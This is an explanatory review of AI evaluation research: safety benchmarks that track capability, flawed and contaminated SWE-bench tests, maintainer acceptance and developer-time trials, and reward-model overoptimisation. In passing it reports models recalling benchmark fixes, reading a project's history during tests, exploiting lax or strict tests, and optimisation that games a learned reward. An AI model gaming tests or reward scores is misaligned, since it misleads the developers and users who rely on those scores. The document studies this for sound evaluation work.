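*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and used the first principal component of the results as each model's capability score. That component captured 71 percent of the variation, and scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

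They then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark and the capability score. They repeated the analysis with 27 base models, and with training compute in place of capability.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
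| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 |
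| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. The study included QuALITY and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) because researchers use them to test ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues conclude that both are simply capability tests when their scores are used to compare models.

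The name of a safety property was a poor guide to how scores on its benchmarks correlated with general capability. BBQ, a bias benchmark, has ambiguous questions, where the text does not give enough information to answer, and disambiguated questions, where it does. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −0.37, and scores on the disambiguated ones at 0.77. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported scores on them as a safety result.

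Even two scores for the same property can behave differently. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One common measure of this, the Brier score, is lower for better models and splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

Here c is the model's confidence, a(c) is its accuracy at that confidence, and E is the average over questions. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. The second part is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, which makes the more accurate model look better calibrated. Across chat models, Brier scores on the knowledge test MMLU correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based only on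 the first part correlated at 0.20.

Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability and look for safety properties that don't track capability. They also want developers to claim progress on safety only when it has improved relative to capability. They considered a simpler rule, comparing safety methods only on the same model, but doubt it would last. Image recognition researchers once adopted a similar rule, then drifted back to scores that a more capable model could raise.

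### What the correlations leave open

Ren and colleagues published a summary online, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. A reader objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a high correlation could partly reflect that training. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations were not causal and said the method made most sense within one class or family of models. The study's 26 chat models included eight sizes of Qwen 1.5. Comparing only those would have held the developer constant, and probably most of the training method.

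Some of the study's results support the reader's objection. Capability correlated with resistance to human-written jailbreaks at −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. The benchmark and the range of capability were similar in both groups, so the difference probably comes from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their most capable models, the correlation for WMDP could change sign even if the test stayed the same.

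A high correlation between safety benchmark scores and general capability means that capability could explain a rising safety score, but doesn't show that it did. A low correlation doesn't show that safety work raised the score either, because exposure to the test could have done so.

### Later studies

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks meant to measure ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same safety property, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. The overall results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

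BBQ accuracy again behaved like a score on a reasoning test. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reads carelessly. Training the careless model to read better would raise its BBQ accuracy without changing how it ranks job applicants. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

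They also found that factors other than capability make safety scores agree. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the grader was a better predictor of their agreement than whether they claimed to measure the same property.

An agent's inability to act can look like caution. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone. General performance correlated at 0.91 with how often a model took any relevant action at a risky moment, but only at 0.24 with how often it chose the safe action once it acted. If a benchmark counts an agent as safe because it can't press the right button to send money to a fraudster, training that makes the agent more competent can lower its score even if its choices improve.

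### Adjusting for capability

Analysts can check whether two scores are still correlated among models of similar capability. If x and y are two safety scores and c is capability, the partial correlation is

r(xy given c) = (r(xy) − r(xc) · r(yc)) / √((1 − r(xc)²)(1 − r(yc)²))

Suppose two safety tests each correlate at 0.8 with capability and at 0.7 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, so capability accounts for nearly all of their agreement.

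In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied a rank-based version of this adjustment to agent benchmarks, using MMLU and GPQA scores to measure capability. One of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Across 19 models, safety on AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance on a separate test after adjustment. This is some evidence that AgentHarm measures more than capability, although the 95 percent interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

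Small samples can easily mislead this kind of analysis. Wang and colleagues first saw an apparent trade-off between scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe agent behaviour from unsafe. The correlation was −0.64 among the seven models they had then, but it was 0.02 when they used 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

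Across 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With 19 more models included, the correlation was −0.16. Chance could explain the change, but a developer who relied on the first figure might have expected gains in capability to make misconduct worse.

Adjusting for capability accounts only for the capabilities an analyst has measured. MMLU and GPQA, for example, don't test planning or tool use, which matter a great deal for an agent.

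Analysts should also leave the safety tests out when computing the component they adjust for. Krakauer removed the first component from his five tests and found that the residuals were mostly negatively correlated, averaging −0.24, which he took as a sign of specialised abilities. But the five tests had nearly equal weights, so each model's residuals had to sum to about zero. Any five quantities that have equal variance and sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever they measure. Safety tests included in the component could seem to conflict for the same reason.

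### Comparing versions and randomising the change

Comparing models from one developer removes some differences between companies. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores models on human-rights scenarios, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher on capability than Gemini 3 Flash and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. Within these two families, the more capable model was at most slightly safer on this test. But the models in each pair differ in more than capability, and differences in safety training could have hidden an effect of capability in either direction.

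A closer comparison is between a base model and the chat model trained from it. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models than in base models. The correlation between calibration and accuracy was low in both groups, so it did not reveal that the further training had made calibration worse.

A developer can test the effect of one training change by making it the only systematic difference between groups of training runs. Suppose a company wants to know whether extra training on truthful answers reduces the false statements its users see. It could start thirty training runs from the same saved model and randomly assign them to three groups of ten. One group would get the truthful answers, another the same amount of ordinary text, and the third material chosen to raise general capability. The company would then compare the groups on TruthfulQA,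 on capability tests and on false statements in realistic use.

If the first group makes fewer false statements than the second, the training worked, regardless of its effect on the TruthfulQA score. If the third group improves as much as the first, general capability training works just as well. Repeating each kind of run ten times shows how much the results vary by chance. None of the studies in this section randomised a training change, although researchers have trained models directly on alignment evaluations, as a later section describes.

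### When capability is the route to safety

Some safety properties probably do improve because models become more capable. A medical assistant that knows more pharmacology should recommend fewer dangerous doses, and patients benefit even if no safety team contributed to the improvement. In such cases, training improves the outcome by making the model more capable. An analyst who adjusts for capability would subtract that benefit and might conclude that the training had no effect.

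Ren and colleagues accept much of this. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, they expect the property to improve in later models anyway, so they advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist. In their summary, they describe the ideal as training that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to design benchmarks that don't follow capability. A method that made every capable model truthful would raise the correlation between truthfulness and capability, so its success would make the truthfulness benchmark look worse by that standard.

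Greater capability can also increase other risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. The training that reduces dosing errors may therefore also make a model more useful to someone planning an attack.

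Whether to adjust a safety score for general capability depends on the claim being made. A hospital choosing the assistant that makes the fewest dosing errors should use the unadjusted error rate. A developer who claims that a new safety method raised a model's score needs to show that the score rose more than it would have with ordinary training.

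## Coding benchmarks, accepted code and developers' time

Good code is easier to recognise than safe conduct. Software projects keep a public record of the changes they accept, and researchers can measure how long programmers take to finish a task. Coding is therefore one of the few areas where researchers can compare a benchmark score with the outcome it is meant to represent.

Much of this work concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 12 open-source projects. For each task, a user had reported a problem on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and a programmer had later fixed it.

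### How hidden tests grade a change

The model receives the user's report and the project's code as it stood before the fix. After the model edits the code, a program runs tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, while the rest passed before and should still pass, which catches damage to the rest of the project. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

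The tests come from the original fix, and nobody reads the model's code. So a model can pass with code that a maintainer would find clumsy, or fail with a correct fix that works differently from the original.

Developers can also raise the score without changing the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. Together with a better test environment and new limits on how much text a model could use, the upgrade raised scores significantly. Users get that gain only if their own tools improve in a similar way. Some other ways of raising the score don't help users. For example, a model could copy the human fix from a project's stored history, so Epoch AI deletes everything in that history after the date of the issue report and blocks network access.

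### What maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether projects would accept code that passes the tests. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had merged into their code years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR divided every acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model's rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent.

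After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions. The maintainers' main reasons for rejection were poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the reported problem. The Decoder noted that many rejections were for basic functional errors, which the tests had missed.

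The review differed from ordinary practice. The problems were old, and maintainers might have recognised the human fixes. They couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The human baseline is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 fixes. Chance could easily move it by ten points, and METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty.

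A 24-point gap between score and acceptance is by itself little evidence for or against the interventional claim. If acceptance were always 24 points below the score, raising the score by ten points would also raise acceptance by ten. A developer should discount a gain only if the gap widens as scores rise.

### Whether acceptance kept pace with the score

METR estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. Its adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that the score rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Both rose a lot, which supports the predictive claim in this case.

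The 9.6-point difference has a standard error of 5.5, so its 95 percent interval is roughly −1 to 20. METR calls this weak evidence, partly because the result changes with the choice of models and projects. When GPT-5 is left out because it was not the best model on this benchmark at its release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On the project Sphinx, acceptance rose 21.4 points a year more slowly than the score, but on scikit-learn it rose 12.1 points faster. The result also depends on dividing acceptance by 68 percent, which increases any rise in acceptance by almost half. Without that adjustment, the difference is 15.5 points with a standard error of 4.6, which chance would rarely produce.

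Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the number that also satisfied the maintainers barely changed. Many problems went from failing the tests to passing them with code the maintainers thought poor. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the number passing the tests rose by only three, and most of the improvement was in code quality. Judged by test scores alone, the first step was a large advance and the second a small one. With 95 problems, some of these differences could be due to luck.

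### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one user asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a fix that uses any other name fails, even though that name doesn't appear in the user's request. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the problem description. One original fix to a mathematics library solved three problems, and the benchmark tests all three but describes only one.

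METR had found this much less often: in a small check of changes that failed the tests, maintainers judged that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that a strong model kept failing. Weak models fail mostly because their code is wrong. As models improve, they solve the fair problems, and flawed tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

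A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a parameter of that name.

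OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the problems before, but not how much that raised their scores. Measuring the effect would take a controlled experiment, like those that train a model on half the questions.

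On a 500-problem benchmark, 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. The audit does not prove that this rise came from exposure, but a developer could no longer rule that out from the score alone. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software work, stopped reporting its scores, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

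### How flawed tests distort a gain

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. Seventy have sound tests, twenty have strict tests that also require some unstated detail, and ten have lax tests that pass any attempt. A model can write a correct fix for half the problems of each kind, but its fixes never include the unstated details. It passes 35 of the problems with sound tests, none with strict tests and all ten with lax tests.

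| Change to the model | Score | Problems correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 50 |
| It learns to fix 60 percent of each kind | 52 | 60 |
| It memorises the unstated details | 55 | 50 |
| It stops finishing its work on the lax problems | 45 | 45 |

Under strict tests, a change that enables a model to solve ten more problems raises its score by only seven points, while a change that exposes it to details it can memorise raises the score by ten without making it any better at coding. A laboratory that kept whichever change scored higher would keep the wrong one. Lax tests fail to show when a model has got worse.

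These flaws favour training methods that teach a model what the tests happen to require. Running the benchmark again repeats the error, as it would with a biased AI judge.

### The successor benchmark

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and its public part contains 731 of them. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs that models had been exposed to these tasks, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Within eight months, the best score on the public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent.

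OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which led the company to withdraw its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken. Some tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements that the tests enforced, and a few had misleading instructions. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks was lax tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

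If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70. A score of 80.3 therefore means the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because the tests were lax or because it guessed or remembered what they checked for.

But broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise. Even if models had gone from passing none to passing all of them, that would account for only 30 of the 57 points, so at least 27 points came from tasks in which OpenAI found no serious fault. Some of those points could still come from exposure, or from answers that models looked up during the test. The standard program for running the benchmark left the project's full history where the model could read it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The center hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own runs, but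 warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the answers.

Some benchmark makers have responded by grading more of what maintainers care about. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that combines hidden tests with a checklist written by maintainers, covering behaviour, style and project conventions. A change that fails an essential item gets zero. This broader grading should narrow the gap METR found, although developers can also learn to satisfy a published scoring method.

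### What merge records can tell

Researchers can also count how often projects merge the code that AI agents submit. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found average acceptance rates ranging from 45 percent for GitHub's Copilot to 83 percent for OpenAI's Codex. These rates depend on the difficulty of the task and the project's practices as well as the quality of the agent.

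Merge rates also depend on who does the merging. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 attempts by agents to make software run faster. Projects merged 57 percent of them. For Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 81 to 95 percent of the merged attempts were merged by the person operating the agent. Of 306 fixes that operators merged themselves, 209 were merged within an hour, nearly all without a written comment from any human.

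Independent reviewers are stricter about code they know a model wrote. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5 percent of reviewers were willing to accept new tests from a person without further explanation if the automated checks passed, but 61.5 percent would accept the same from an AI. For documentation changes, the figures were 85.4 and 66.9 percent. In ordinary projects, a model's acceptance rate therefore depends partly on what reviewers think of AI. METR avoided this problem by hiding who wrote each change.

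### Trials of developers' time

Companies want coding models to help their programmers finish sooner, as well as to produce code that gets accepted. From February to June 2025, METR tested whether AI tools sped up experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent, although the developers had believed that AI was speeding them up. The best models of the time could already solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

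METR began a second trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect on time.

METR considers these later estimates unreliable because some developers and tasks were kept out of the trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

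Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time needed by 5 percent on six of them and by 60 percent on the other four. The average saving is 27 percent. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of a trial, the average saving in the trial is about 13 percent. Randomising the remaining seven tasks gives a fair estimate of the saving on those tasks, but that estimate is only about half the saving across all ten.

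Recording time had also become harder, because some developers did other work while their agents ran. Some developers never finished the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

Even a perfect version of these trials would not test whether raising benchmark scores saves developers time, because the trials compare working with AI tools to working without them. A model could save developers a lot of time even if the training that added its last ten benchmark points saved them no extra time. The slowdown in early 2025 also doesn't show that raising scores was useless, since a lower-scoring model might have slowed the developers even more.

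### Changing the model and keeping the developers

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses a 19-day loss of access to Claude Fable 5 as a natural experiment. A US export control directive cut off all customers on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model, and they regained access on 1 July. In the meantime, most users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0 percent for Fable 5.

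Hua tracked 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, and compared the share of their code changes that projects merged within seven days. With access to Fable 5, this share was 1.4 points higher than during the suspension (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied developers who switched to a newer Claude model at five other releases, which raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by 5 to 18 points. These developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

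In pooled records, differences between developers can look like differences between models. Following the same developers avoids this mistake. Over seven days in July and August, projects merged a larger share of changes by Opus 4.8 than by Fable 5, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. Within the same developer and project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

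The result is weaker evidence against benchmarks than the title suggests, mainly because the outcome measured was the merge rate. Before the upgrades, developers got 94.5 percent of their changes merged, so even a perfect model could have added only 5.5 points. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95 percent of the merged ones had been merged by their own authors. A merge therefore shows that the developer thought the work was done, and a model that wrote cleaner code or saved an hour of checking might not change the merge rate.

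Hua looked at outcomes that had more room to change. The share of changes merged within an hour stayed at about 75 percent. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4 percent more changes a week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from 4.9 percent fewer to 10.2 percent more, so the benefit could still be large enough for a company to pay for. Many developers also did not return to Fable 5 after the suspension ended. It was named in only 27 percent of the group's changes, down from 82 percent before the suspension, which dilutes any effect of having access.

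Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give agents work that older models can already do. If so, the score may have measured a real improvement in ability, but on problems that developers weren't giving to agents. The training could become useful later, once people learn to trust the model with harder work.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, a hard task with plenty of room for improvement. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not withhold the tasks that suited AI best. This was a pilot with a single task, but it shows that replacing a model can matter a lot when the outcome measure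 can detect the difference.

Both studies compare different models, which is what a buyer needs. But Fable 5 differs from Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in many ways, and no one can say which of those differences raised its score or which helped its users. To test the interventional claim, a developer would need two versions of one model, identical except for the training that raised the score. The developer would randomly assign programmers to a version without telling them which, and give both groups the same tasks. Maintainers who had not taken part would review the code without knowing which version was used, and the study would record the programmers' time and any faults that appeared later. Repeating this for a dozen different kinds of training would show whether larger gains in the score tend to bring larger benefits to users, which is the trial-level association that CAST's cardiologists lacked.

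### Paid work outside the benchmark

Other measures suggest that models became much more useful while coding scores were rising. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video, design and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

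The models account for only part of this rise. By mid-2026 the best result was 15.8 percent, from Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents by then also had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. These additions benefit a client who hires such a system, but not someone who uses the same model in a chat window.

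The center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge scored two newer models much too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9 percent where humans gave 6.3, and Opus 4.8 18.8 percent where humans gave 8.3. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude, which a judge could see only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in almost the right order, but a laboratory that used it to estimate how much clients would gain from an upgrade would have overestimated the gain several times over.

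Human reviewers judged that Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, whereas Hua found no clear difference between the two models in merged code. Most of the freelance projects were not programming, and Opus 4.8 failed more than nine in ten of them, so a better model had far more room to show an advantage.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar trend in the company's own research work. The estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success in October's report ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. These increases make it implausible that the gains on coding benchmarks were all inflation, but they cannot show which training produced the improvement.

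High scores also did not guarantee that a model could do a particular employer's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of general capability.

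## Reward models and the effect of optimising a learned score

A program can test whether code works, but not whether a letter is tactful or an explanation is clear. To score qualities like these, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its output as the score. They then raise the score in measurable steps, so an experiment can record the outcome at every step, whereas the heart trial and the school studies could compare only a few points.

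### How developers train and use a reward model

To train a reward model, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same request and has people mark the better one in each pair. The reward model gives every answer a number, r. Training adjusts these numbers to predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) in *RewardBench 2* give as

P(people prefer answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

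If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73 percent of the time. With a 3-point lead, the figure is 95 percent.

The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward model was trained on human choices, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers also train on ratings from a product's users, which a later section covers.

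Both methods move the answers away from what the model would have written on its own. Researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new answers y. Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of an answer before and after optimisation, and the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n selection the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

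### The gold-scorer experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how the outcome changed as a language model was optimised for a learned score. Having people judge answers at every point in the optimisation would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the target outcome. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

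The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation cuts into the gain. The researchers fitted both constants separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

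One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado. Its own score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

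Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β shrank steadily as the reward models grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

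A gold scorer is only a substitute for people. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The gold and small models were also of the same type, so they may have made the same mistakes. In that case, human approval could peak earlier than the gold score did.

### Finding the point where more selection hurts

The fitted values of α and β vary with the reward model, so the values here are only illustrative. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n selection, and the reward model's own score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

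| Answers to choose from | d | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, at d = α/2β = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 answers per request. The interventional claim holds up to that point, and beyond it each rise in the score lowers the outcome. A developer who generates 60,000 answers per request does about as well as one who generates 4, but uses 15,000 times the compute. Selection makes the outcome worse than no selection only beyond d = α/β = 4, or about 24 million answers.

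If a better reward model halves β and leaves α unchanged, the peak moves to d = 4 and the highest gold score doubles to 2. The better model reaches that peak with 24 million answers, the same number that would have reduced the first model's gain to zero.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is a gold score of 1.36 at a d of about 2.7. A developer can move the peak to a larger d by collecting new preferences during training and retraining the reward model on them. If α and β stay the same and the total distance d is split equally among k rounds, the gold score rises by βd log k, which is 0.94 for two rounds in this example. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short.

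Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to get the same improvement, partly because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. A stopping point found for one method therefore does not carry over to the other.

### How preference data limits the gain

The 2022 experiment found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that in a simplified model the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

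σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. The gain stops growing once K passes the logarithm, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good.

In the most favourable case, p = 1, the limit on useful KL divergence is 7.6 with 1,000 comparisons and 14.5 with a million. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the greatest possible gain by only 38 percent.

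Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gold score. A developer can use it to estimate where to stop training, but not how far quality falls if training continues.

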